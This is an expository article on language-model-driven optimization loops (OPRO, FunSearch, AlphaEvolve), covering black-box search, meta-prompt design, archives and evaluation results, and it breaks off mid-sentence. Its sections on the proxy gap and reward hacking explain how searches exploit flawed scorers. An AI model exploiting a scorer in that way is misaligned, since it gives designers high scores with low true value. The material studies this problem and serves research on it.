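# Optimization by prompting: how language models climb a score, and how the climb exploits flawed scorers

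## Black-box search, scorers and learning from reward

Optimization by prompting is a method for improving anything that a language model can write down and a computer can grade, such as an instruction, a list of numbers or a program. The model reads earlier attempts and their grades, then writes new attempts. A separate procedure grades these, the best go into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights stay the same throughout. Yang, Wang and colleagues named the method OPRO in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) and used it mainly to search for good instructions.

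One of their runs, for example, used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The language model PaLM 2-L solved the problems with a short instruction at the start of its answer. A version of the same model with extra training in following instructions wrote these short instructions. The run began with the first instruction below and produced the other four within six steps.

| Step | Instruction | Accuracy on the training sample |
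|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem. | 60.5% |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2% |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3% |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9% |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2% |

In a simplified version of the search, the model receives a prompt containing these five instructions, their accuracies, a few sample problems, and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. The model writes a sixth. PaLM 2-L then answers the problems in the training sample using that instruction, and its accuracy becomes the instruction's score. The sixth instruction joins the list for the next round. In the actual run, the prompt held the best 20 instructions so far, and the model wrote eight new ones at each step. At step 107 it produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," which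 reached 80.2%.

Each instruction is a candidate, a complete proposed solution. The proposer is the model that writes candidates, the scorer is the procedure that grades them, and the meta-prompt is the prompt that contains the task description and the list of scored candidates.

### Search with only a score to go on

This kind of problem is called black-box optimization. Let X be the set of possible candidates, and let S be the scorer, a function that gives each candidate x a numerical score S(x). The task is to find an x that makes S(x) as large as possible, but the optimizer can learn about S only by choosing an x and getting back S(x). It has no formula for S and no slope to show which changes would raise the score. *solar* (2024) provides a typical benchmark, a simulator of a solar thermal power plant that takes input values and returns output values without showing the optimizer what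 happens in between. The accuracy of "Let's do the math!" is also a black box, since nobody can work it out without running the problems.

Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, gives the general black-box algorithm in four lines. At step t, the algorithm has a history of every candidate it has tried and its score, (x₀, S(x₀)), …, (xₜ₋₁, S(xₜ₋₁)). It uses that history to choose a probability distribution Dₜ over X, draws a candidate xₜ from Dₜ, queries S(xₜ), and adds the new pair to the history. Black-box methods differ in how they choose Dₜ. A language model can supply Dₜ, with part of the history in the meta-prompt and the model's probabilities over possible texts as the distribution. *Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization* (2019) had already used a learned optimizer in this role, one that takes all past queries and responses and returns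 the next query, under a limit of T queries. That optimizer was trained for the task, whereas OPRO uses a general-purpose model without further training.

The fit is imperfect because the algorithm in Doerr's model has no information about S beyond the class of functions it comes from. A meta-prompt describes the task and gives examples of it, and the language model has already been trained on a great deal of arithmetic. In a warm-up experiment by Yang and colleagues, a language model had to recover the slope and intercept of a line from scored guesses. They kept the error formula out of the prompt because the model could often compute the answer directly from it.

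Theorists judge a black-box method by the number of queries it makes before it finds a good enough candidate. That count leaves out the computation between queries. Doerr points out that some NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm, therefore need only a modest number of queries, because the algorithm can compute for any length of time before each one. When a language model proposes the candidates, that computation also takes time and money. A fair comparison of two methods therefore has to give both the same budget, and the winner may depend on whether the budget is measured in scorer calls, model calls, money or time.

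### Four older ways of choosing the next candidate

Random search draws every candidate from one fixed distribution and uses the scores only at the end, to pick the best. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found it more efficient than a regular grid for choosing the settings of a neural network. Most of those settings matter little, so a grid wastes trials. If only one of two settings matters, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. Bergstra and Bengio recommend random search as the natural baseline for any method that adapts to its earlier trials. The recommendation also applies to language models, because independent sampling (drawing many candidates from the same prompt without feedback and keeping the best) is random search with a very well-informed distribution.

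Hill climbing keeps one current candidate. It makes a small change to it, scores the result, and keeps the change if the score went up. Otherwise, it tries another change. For a salesman who wants the shortest route through a set of cities, the change might be to swap two cities in the order. The only feedback hill climbing uses is how the new score compares with the current one. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that scores higher than any other candidate one small change away but may still be far worse than the best.

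An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates. Selection discards those with the lowest scores, and variation makes new ones from the survivors, either by mutation, which randomly changes one candidate, or by crossover, which mixes parts of two. Corne and Lones (2018), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, give 4 to 8% as a typical chance that mutation alters any one component. Many versions use only the ranking of the scores. In tournament selection, for instance, the algorithm picks three or four candidates at random and the best of them becomes a parent. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) describes an evolutionary algorithm as a probabilistic hill climb with many search points at once.

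Eiben and Schoenauer write in *Evolutionary Computing* that the score is very often the only information an evolutionary algorithm has about the problem. Blind search proposes candidates without using any knowledge of what they mean, and random mutation is the clearest example. Blind search can still learn from its scores. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method for lists of numbers, uses its samples to estimate which directions improve the score and moves that way, without any information about what the numbers stand for.

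Bayesian optimization suits scorers that are slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to all the scores so far. The surrogate gives each untried candidate a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. An acquisition function combines these into one number, the expected usefulness of querying that candidate, and the method queries the candidate with the highest number. The usual acquisition function, expected improvement, tends to favour candidates with high predicted scores and candidates with high uncertainty. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that the acquisition function takes little compute, so the method can search it thoroughly before each real query. Bayesian optimization uses the actual values of all past scores, not just their ranking. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says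 it works best with inputs of up to about 20 dimensions and a limit of a few hundred queries.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the True Potential*, place OPRO near the evolutionary algorithms. The list of best candidates resembles a population under selection, and writing new ones resembles mutation and crossover. The comparison describes how OPRO keeps candidates well, but it is less convincing for the variation step, which is undirected in a standard evolutionary algorithm and which in a language model depends on what the words mean.

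### Policies, rewards and credit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after some or all of its actions. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the average total reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the field in much these terms. A language model is a policy, since it maps the text so far to probabilities over the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning can change that policy by changing the model's weights, while prompted search leaves the weights unchanged.

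Reinforcement learning can also be treated as a search, with a whole policy as the candidate and its average total reward as the score. Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990), in *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, observed that theories of machine learning usually describe learning as a search through an abstract space. But a single total doesn't show which steps produced it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem, a name that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Lecture notes from Ontario Tech University illustrate it with a game in which a player gains the decisive advantage thirty moves before the win. The reward comes only at the end, and because the opponent does not always reply in the same way, a move that led to a win may have worked only by luck.

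Prompted search has a credit assignment problem of its own, because each candidate is scored as a whole and the proposer has to guess which parts raised the score. On the GSM8K test set, Yang and colleagues measured 71.8% for "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem together." A prompt combining the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step," scored only 49.4%. Anyone who had credited the 71.8% to the words "step by step" would have expected a much higher score.

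### The score and the true value

The true value of a candidate, V(x), is how well it does what its designer wanted, whether or not the scorer detects it. In the GSM8K run, the score S(x) was accuracy on a fixed 3.5% of the training problems, about 260. The aim was an instruction that helps with problems of this kind in general, so after the search Yang and colleagues measured accuracy again on 1,319 test problems that the search had not used. Test accuracy is a better approximation of V than S is, but it is still not V itself. The difference S(x) − V(x) is the proxy gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the corresponding quantity for reinforcement learning as the reward the agent receives for an action minus the reward the action truly deserves.

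Reward hacking happens when a search climbs an imperfect score and ends with candidates that do badly on the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, explain it with a cleaning robot. The house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A candidate is a choice of rooms to clean. Suppose the scorer gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then has a score of S = 1 and a true value of V = 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen has S = 0 and V = 2. A search that compares the two plans by score picks the attic, so the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

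The attic plan's score is exactly right, with a proxy gap of 0, while the other plan has a gap of −2. The search picks the wrong plan because the scorer's error differs between candidates. If the error were the same for every candidate, the search would still pick the right one. A scorer flaw is a region of candidates that the scorer overrates, and an exploit is a candidate that owes its high score to such a flaw.

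Leaving something out of the score does not always do harm. If the scorer gives credit for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no plan scores strictly higher than another under S but strictly lower under V. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if such a reversal exists and unhackable otherwise. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only if one function is constant or both rank the policies identically. Over any finite set of policies, at least one unhackable pair exists beyond these trivial cases, though a designer still has to find it.

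Calling a score hackable means only that optimizing it can go wrong. A robot that now cleans the bedroom and the kitchen could also raise its score by adding the attic, and then S = 1 and V = 3. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that hackability does not settle whether the optimized policy does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts closer to practice, with a score that tracks the true value on the behaviour the designer began with. Optimizing that score can break the correlation and leave the designer worse off than before the search.

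Reward hacking happens often enough to worry about. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some such runs, the score and the true value rise together at first, then the true value collapses while the score keeps climbing, so someone watching only the score would think the run was going well.

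A proposer can exploit a flawed scorer without intending to cheat or understanding the task. In another case that Skalse and colleagues list, evolution, with no knowledge of radio, produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of generating its own.

A language model does bring knowledge of that sort to every proposal, which leaves two questions about the prompted loop. First, what kind of search does it carry out? The model may use the scores in the list, as hill climbing and Bayesian optimization do, or it may mostly draw good guesses from its training, in which case the loop is a compute-heavy form of random search. Second, where does the search go, and how soon, once S and V differ?

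## How a prompt with past candidates and scores produces the next candidate

In OPRO, the language model that proposes new instructions receives scores only as text. The scorer's result for each instruction becomes a line in the next prompt, such as "score: 63", and the model processes that line the same way as the rest of the prompt.

1. Score one or more starting candidates.
2. Build the meta-prompt from a description of the task, a few examples of it, the best 20 candidates so far with their scores, and a request for a new candidate that scores higher.
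3. Run the model on this meta-prompt eight times to get up to eight new candidates.
4. Score the new candidates and add them to the record.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the model no longer finds better candidates or when the run reaches its limit, which Yang and colleagues set at 200 steps for their instruction searches.

As a formula, each new candidate is a random draw:

xₖ₊₁ ~ p(x | task, Hₖ)

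Hₖ is the retained history after step k (the 20 best candidates and their scores). p is the model's probability distribution over texts, given everything in the prompt. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole candidate is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The tutorial *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026) calls a language model a conditional sampler for this reason. The model's weights never change, so the loop can learn only through changes in Hₖ.

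Scores affect the next candidate in two ways. Ordinary code uses them to select the 20 candidates that stay in the prompt, and the model may use the displayed numbers to choose which of those to build on. A rising score doesn't show that the model is using the numbers, because even a model that ignored them would be writing variations on candidates that the code had kept for their high scores.

### Fitting a line

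The effect of the displayed numbers is easiest to see in the warm-up experiment on linear regression. Yang and colleagues generated 50 points from a line y = wx + b, with x running from 1 to 50, and added random noise. A candidate was a pair (w, b), and its score was the squared error, so lower was better. Each run began with five random pairs, with both numbers between 10 and 20. One prompt lists (18, 15) with an error of 10,386,334, then (17, 18) with an error of 9,204,724, followed by a request for a pair with a lower error than any listed.

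Of the three models tested, gpt-4 was the best at inferring a direction from such a list. When the error fell as the pairs went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), it was the most likely to propose (8, 4). A random mutation of (8, 5) could just as easily have gone back to (8, 6). The table gives the average number of distinct pairs each model tried, and the steps it took, before finding the best pair.

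| True (w, b) | text-bison | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, 14), inside the starting range | 40.0 pairs, 5.8 steps | 36.0 pairs, 7.6 steps | 17.2 pairs, 4.0 steps |
| (3, 5), just outside | 55.8 pairs, 9.8 steps | 39.6 pairs, 10.8 steps | 33.0 pairs, 12.2 steps |
| (2, 30), farther outside | 126.4 pairs, 31.4 steps | 125.6 pairs, 42.8 steps | 99.0 pairs, 38.0 steps |
| (36, −1), farther outside | 174.0 pairs, 35.8 steps | 142.2 pairs, 45.4 steps | 116.4 pairs, 50.4 steps |

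The starting range contains 121 pairs of whole numbers, so 17 is far fewer than an exhaustive search would need. The counts rise quickly once the answer lies outside that range. They also exclude repeated pairs, which were common. In the last row, gpt-4 had about 400 chances to propose a pair (eight at each of 50 steps) and proposed only 116 different ones, although every prompt asked for a pair not on the list. Yang and colleagues confirm that the models did not reliably follow this request. A repeated pair needs no new scorer call, but it still uses a model call.

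Some runs got stuck. In one common pattern, the best pairs all had w too small and b too large, and the model kept proposing to raise w or to lower b. Either change alone can increase the error. Suppose the true pair is (15, 14) and the best pair so far is (14, 39), which has a squared error of 10,425 without noise. Raising w to 15 increases the error to 31,250, and lowering b to 38 increases it to 10,525. To reduce the error using whole numbers, the model has to raise w by 1 and lower b by at least 11 in the same proposal. Sampling several proposals at each step made such stalls less common. The loop had similar trouble with travelling-salesman routes, where it solved small problems but did badly on larger ones.

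### Choices in the meta-prompt

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the meta-prompt by changing one at a time. They ran each version three times on GSM8K and on a sports-knowledge task from Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

"Large Language Models as Optimizers" sorts the candidates from worst to best, so the best ones come just before the place where the model starts writing. With this order, the final instructions were better, and the search reached them sooner, than with the reverse order or a random one. The paper suggests that the model's output depends most on the text nearest the end of its prompt, a known bias in language models. If so, sorting acts partly like selection in an evolutionary algorithm, because it gives the best candidates the most influence on the next one.

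The list is limited to 20 instructions because a prompt has limited room. This limit also delays the effect of a discovery. After the model finds a much better instruction, it writes others like it, and these gradually push the weaker ones off the list. Once only good instructions remain, often several steps later, all eight proposals improve together. Later systems also do well with a list of the best candidates. *LLM-AutoDiff* (2025) found that a rolling record of the best prompts consistently beat versions with little or no history. *A General LLM Framework for Query Refinement* (2026) found that, in a search for better database queries, a summary of the history plus a running set of the best candidates did better than the full log or the summary alone.

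Eight proposals per step is a compromise. A few bad candidates in the prompt can mislead the model, especially early in a run, and generating several proposals makes it more likely that at least one is good. But for a fixed total of scored instructions, more proposals per step means fewer steps, and so fewer chances to use earlier results. Yang and colleagues compared 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 proposals per step with the same total, and eight did best overall.

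Temperature controls how random the model's writing is. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. Yang and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0 to 2, and 1.0 worked best. At 0 and 0.5 the model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps, while at 1.5 and 2.0 it more often ignored the past candidates in the prompt. In *Large Language Models as Evolutionary Optimizers*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead change the temperature during the run, adding 0.1 whenever 20 generations in a row bring no new best candidate.

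The meta-prompt also contained three sample problems, which show the model what kind of task the instruction is for. Results were clearly worse without them, and ten samples were no better than three. EvoPrompt, a rival method that asks a model to combine and mutate two earlier prompts, uses no such examples. When Yang and colleagues started EvoPrompt from generic instructions on GSM8K, its instructions got worse.

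The most relevant test of how the model uses scores showed them rounded to whole percentages, grouped into 20 bands, or not at all. The model proposed better instructions when it could see the scores. But even when the scores were hidden, the model could see the candidates' ranking because they were listed from worst to best, and code still chose which 20 to show. The result suggests that seeing the size of the differences helps a model that already has a ranking. The test didn't measure how well the loop would work without either scores or a ranking.

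Yang and colleagues also compared the loop with a single batch of 50 instructions. The batch's prompt had sample problems and the same request as the loop's prompt, but its only past candidate was the starting instruction with its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem," which scored 60.8% on the test problems. After about the same number of proposals, the loop found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%. On the sports task, the best of the 50 scored 80.0% on the test problems, while by step 4 the loop had found an instruction that scored 84.5%. The past candidates made a large difference, at least on GSM8K. Still, a prompt whose only past candidate is a weak instruction may keep all 50 proposals close to it, so independent sampling could probably do better with a different prompt.

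### Results on math problems

Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems was 80.2% with the "Take a deep breath" instruction, compared with 71.8% with the standard human-written phrase, "Let's think step by step." The table shows the best result for each pairing of a model that wrote the instruction and a model that used it to solve the problems.

| Source of the instruction | Accuracy when PaLM 2-L solves | Accuracy when text-bison solves |
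|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L with instruction training | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 79.9% | not reported |
| text-bison | not reported | 68.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| gpt-4 | 74.5% | 62.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% | 64.4% |

The gain depends heavily on which model solves the problems. PaLM 2-L got only 34.0% without any instruction, so an instruction could help a lot. Text-bison got 56.8% without one, and the best instruction beat the human phrase by only about four points. In both columns gpt-4 wrote the weakest instructions, although it had been the best at inferring which direction to move in the regression task. Skill at following a trend in a list of numbers may not help much when the candidates are sentences whose effect on another model is hard to predict.

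Yang and colleagues chose the instructions in this table by their test accuracy, which makes the figures slightly too high. With 1,319 test problems, this selection is unlikely to explain an eight-point gap. On Big-Bench Hard, the loop's instructions beat the human phrase by more than five points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L, and on 15 with text-bison.

Training accuracy on Big-Bench Hard was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that this does little harm if every instruction is overrated by a similar amount, since the best one on the training sample would still be the best on new problems. To check, they set aside a validation set, used only for monitoring, on GSM8K and the sports task. Validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy. This is reassuring about the run as a whole, but the curves show averages, so the top-ranked instruction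 could still be overrated more than the others.

All the models in these experiments date from 2023, and current ones are several generations ahead. The results show that the loop could work with those models, but they are much weaker evidence about what limits it now.

### Smaller models

Even in that generation, the loop needed a capable model. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024), in *Revisiting OPRO*, repeated the GSM8K search with smaller open models and with Google's Gemini-Pro, using the same type of model to write the instructions and solve the problems in each case. They compared the result with "Let's think step by step," on its own and with two solved examples.

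| Model | Human phrase | Human phrase and two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.26% | 24.87% | 29.81% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52% | 38.13% | 32.13% |
| Llama-2-13B | 32.75% | 37.15% | 31.24% |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.35% | 48.67% | 27.98% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29% | 69.67% | 76.92% |

The search helped Gemini-Pro, but for three of the four smaller models it found instructions that did worse than the human phrase. The exception was Llama-2-7B, whose winning instruction, "The correlation is present," has nothing to do with arithmetic word problems. The search found the same sentence for Llama-2-70B, where it did much worse than the human phrase. A proposer that understood the task would be unlikely to choose that sentence, so the search probably found it by chance in both runs.

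In the regression task, Llama-2-13B had a more basic failure. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, it replied that it had tried gradient descent without success and asked for help finding a better pair. The search with Llama-2-13B also depended heavily on how the meta-prompt worded the request, with four wordings leading to final accuracies between 10.39% and 31.24%. With Gemini-Pro, where OPRO did help, the search took 21 hours, while testing the human phrase took four.

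Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models can't optimize well enough for OPRO. Their figures fit that explanation, but a small model also follows instructions less reliably when it solves the problems. If better instructions hardly change its answers, the scores will hardly differ, and even an excellent proposer can't learn much from them.

### Whether newer models use the scores

A shuffling test gives more direct evidence. The experimenter keeps the past candidates in the prompt but randomly reassigns their scores. If the model then proposes equally good candidates, it was relying on prior knowledge.

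Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, compared true and shuffled results in a search for genes. In each of five rounds, a language model chose 128 genes out of more than 18,000, and recorded laboratory data showed which were hits, meaning that switching the gene off had a large enough effect on the cell. Over five datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 53 hits with the true results in its prompt and 54 with shuffled ones. Two small open models also did no better with true results. Gupta and colleagues concluded that these models chose genes from prior knowledge and did not learn from the experiments.

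A newer model gave a different result. Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, used a similar search, with ten rounds of 100 genes from a library of about 8,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 29.3 hits with true results in its prompt, 20.4 with no results, and 18.4 with shuffled results. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, averaged 21.8 with results and 20.1 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

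The change between the two versions may have little to do with reasoning about results. About 45% of the genes Sonnet 4.5 proposed were not in the library, and random genes replaced many of them. For Sonnet 4.6, 9% were not in the library. The prompt also included the most common opening letters in the names of successful genes. Related genes often have similar names, so ordinary code had already found part of the pattern. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 must have been using the results, because it lost its whole advantage when they were false.

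Other recent results are mostly similar. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) removed the labels that marked past genes as hits, and every language model it tested did worse. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) hid numerical feedback from a model proposing scientific hypotheses, and the final error on both benchmarks was higher than in any version with feedback.

In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) tested how past scores affect individual proposals rather than final results. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 20 trials to choose training settings for a neural network that solves physics equations, stopped the search at various points, shuffled the scores of the earlier trials, and had the model propose again. Shuffling changed about one more of the twelve settings than a control that only rewrote the numbers in another notation (0.0129 as 1.29e-2, for instance). This extra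 change appeared in all 18 runs. Prior knowledge also mattered, since the model's first proposal, made before it had seen any score, typically beat about 92% of randomly chosen settings.

This experiment shows that the scores cause the model to change its proposal, but not that the change is an improvement. When a system contains more than a language model, its other parts may also respond to feedback. *CADS* (2026) tested a biological screening system with the language model removed. The system still confirmed an average of 2.6 true discoveries with true feedback, compared with none when feedback was missing or shuffled, so the surrounding algorithm was using the results by itself.

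Models also differ in how well they build on past candidates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. Models that gave better answers without any search generally finished higher, but some with similar starting ability finished with very different scores. The successful models made many small improvements close to the best candidates so far, while the weaker ones kept trying very different ideas. How often a model improved on the best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its starting ability did. That comparison is partly circular, since a run with frequent improvements will tend to end with a high score. The differences between models with similar starting ability are stronger evidence that building on past candidates is a separate skill.

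Using the scores also doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model repeatedly revised a program that predicts which biological variants work best, and influenced which variants were measured next. Across 36 sets of measurements, the fully model-controlled version had no detectable advantage over random changes on the main metric. The few available measurements had to be used both to train and to judge the program, which may have left the model too little reliable feedback to learn from.

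### What the list leaves out

Even if the model interprets every score correctly, it can learn only from the instructions and scores in its prompt. A full OPRO run can generate 1,600 instructions, but the final prompt contains only the 20 with the highest scores. A bad combination of two good instructions, such as "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step," would soon drop off the list, and then nothing would stop the model from trying it again. Bayesian optimization, by contrast, fits its surrogate to every score so far, including the bad ones. Because OPRO keeps only the best instructions, the 20 in the prompt also tend to be similar in wording and score toward the end of a run, so the model has little evidence about which differences matter.

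The list also gives the model each score as a bare number, such as 79 or 80, with no margin of error. Yang and colleagues report a training accuracy of 60.5% for "Let's solve the problem" in one experiment and 64.4% in another, probably because the two experiments used different samples of about 260 problems. A difference of that size is normal, since the standard error for an accuracy near 60% on 260 problems is about three percentage points. Comparisons within one run are more reliable because every instruction is tested on the same problems, but a one-point lead can still disappear on new problems.

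A single score doesn't show why a candidate did well. Yang and colleagues tried to supply some of this information by replacing the random sample problems with ones that earlier instructions had got wrong, but the results were about the same. They concluded that the model could not tell from the failed problems alone what had caused the mistakes.

More detailed scores can help. *optimize_anything* (2026) compared two versions of a prompt search for a facility-support task. One gave the proposer only a total score, and the other added separate scores for different aspects of the answer. The search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 trial runs with the separate scores, but needed about 600 with only the total. The final test score was also higher with the separate scores, 86.32 against 82.5, because they showed which aspect was weak and the proposer could target it.

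Notes can also preserve some of the reasoning. In the basic gene search by Wainrib and colleagues, the model saw all past results but had to work out its strategy again in every round. In a second version, the model also kept a list of hypotheses with confidence levels and updated it as results came in. This version found 31.4 hits on average, compared with 29.3 for the basic one. But it also received more detailed measurements of each gene's effects, so the notes may account for only part of the gain.

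## Archives, parent selection and the evolution of whole programs

In OPRO, the list of the 20 best instructions is both the loop's memory and the main part of its prompt. That works when each candidate is one sentence long. A program can run to hundreds of lines, so systems that evolve programs keep their history in a separate archive and show the model only a few programs at a time. Each new candidate then takes two random draws:

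z ~ q(z | Aₖ), then xₖ₊₁ ~ p(x | task, z)

Aₖ is the archive after step k, z is the small set of programs that goes into the next prompt, q is the rule that picks them, and p is still the language model's distribution over texts. The loop can now return to a program that looked poor at first, as long as it is still in the archive and q has some chance of picking it.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, works this way. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to evolve short Python functions for open problems in mathematics. One was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest collection of vectors, each a list of n digits from 0 to 2, in which no three vectors add up to zero in every position (counting modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0). The model wrote a function that gives every possible vector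 a priority, and fixed code then added vectors in order of priority, skipping any that would break the rule. The score was the size of the finished set.

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any found before. Any two vectors determine the third that would complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can easily check the set by looking for that third vector for each of the 130,816 pairs. Here the score matches the true value, because a function can score high only by producing a large cap set. The winning function was short enough to read, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a mirror symmetry in it that they used to work out an explicit construction by hand.

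### One generation

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, extends the method from one function to whole files in any programming language. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a generation with a program that trains an image classifier.

1. The archive supplies a parent, which is the program the model will change, and several other programs as inspiration.
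2. Ordinary code builds the prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions, and any background material from the user. In the illustration, the parent has an accuracy of 86.2% and an earlier program has 79.6%.
3. A language model writes a change to the parent. In the illustration, it increases the network's blocks of layers from three to six and switches to a different training algorithm.
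4. Ordinary code applies the change and runs the resulting program.
5. The scorer returns one or more numbers. If testing is expensive, it can start with small tests and run the harder ones only on programs that pass.
6. The archive stores the new program with its scores and output.

For a long file, the model writes its change as a set of edits, each containing an exact passage from the parent and its replacement. For a short program, the user can ask for a complete rewrite. A rewrite can change the whole approach, but it gives the model more chances to break something than an edit, which leaves most of a working program unchanged. Markers in the file show which parts the model may change, and in the illustration the scoring function is outside those parts.

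AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they do not work recursively on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for multiplication methods by gradient descent, and one of these programs found the 48-multiplication method. A program's score depended on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The scorer rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer so that only exact methods counted as successes.

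FunSearch drew about a million samples from a small, fast model, and larger models did not help it. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and its results improve with stronger models. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Since it also has richer prompts and a different archive, the comparison doesn't show how much any one change reduced the number of samples needed.

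### A landscape with two peaks

The simplest q always picks the program with the highest score, but this can fail. Suppose there are only eight possible programs, and an edit moves one or two places left or right, with all four moves equally likely.

| Program | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Cell | A | A | B | B | C | C | D | D |

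A greedy search that starts from program 2 can reach only programs 1, 3 and 4. All three score lower, so program 2 remains the parent for every later edit, and the search never gets past 6 points.

A search that preserves diversity can keep the best program found in each of the four cells and pick each parent at random from the filled cells. Program 3 scores only 4 points, but the search stores it in cell B because that cell is empty. An edit to program 3 can then produce program 5, which has the lowest score of all but is the first in cell C. From there the search can climb to 8. The whole search takes about 24 edits on average, including those that make no progress.

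Greedy selection is faster if the search starts from program 6, which is already on the slope of the higher peak. It reaches program 8 after an average of 4 edits, while the search with cells takes about 5.8 because it applies some edits to parents in other cells.

The cells also have to suit the size of the edits. If every edit moved only one place, the second search would also get stuck. It would discard program 4 because program 3, in the same cell, scores higher, and then it could never reach program 5.

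### Keeping different programs in the archive

The search with cells is a small version of MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced this method for evolutionary algorithms in general. The user chooses a few features of a candidate and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell of the grid keeps the highest-scoring candidate with those features. In a search for fast robots, for example, one cell might hold the fastest tall, light robot and another the fastest short, heavy one. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. This is meant to stop the search from converging on one kind of solution and throwing away weak candidates that could lead to better ones.

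*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives length and complexity as examples of features that a grid of programs might use. Mouret (2018) acknowledges in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that this approach needs more scorer calls. A grid can also fill with programs that differ in length but use the same idea, so its value depends on choosing features that matter.

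Islands address a related failure, in which one lucky early program takes over the archive and every later prompt contains its descendants. An island is a population that evolves separately from the others. FunSearch draws all the programs in a prompt from one island, favoring high scores and short code. It periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from one of the surviving islands. This avoids wasting samples on unpromising islands, but it also reduces the diversity that the islands were meant to protect.

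AlphaEvolve's archive combines ideas from islands and MAP-Elites, although Novikov and colleagues do not give the exact algorithm. They found that scoring programs on several measures often improves results on the one measure that matters. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which makes the examples in the prompts more varied.

### Choosing parents, rejecting copies and choosing models

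AlphaEvolve's code is not public, and several groups have built open versions of the method. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve in 2025. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, present a system of that name from the company Sakana AI, designed to need fewer scorer calls. One way that ShinkaEvolve chooses parents is to rank the programs on an island by score and give the program with rank rᵢ this probability:

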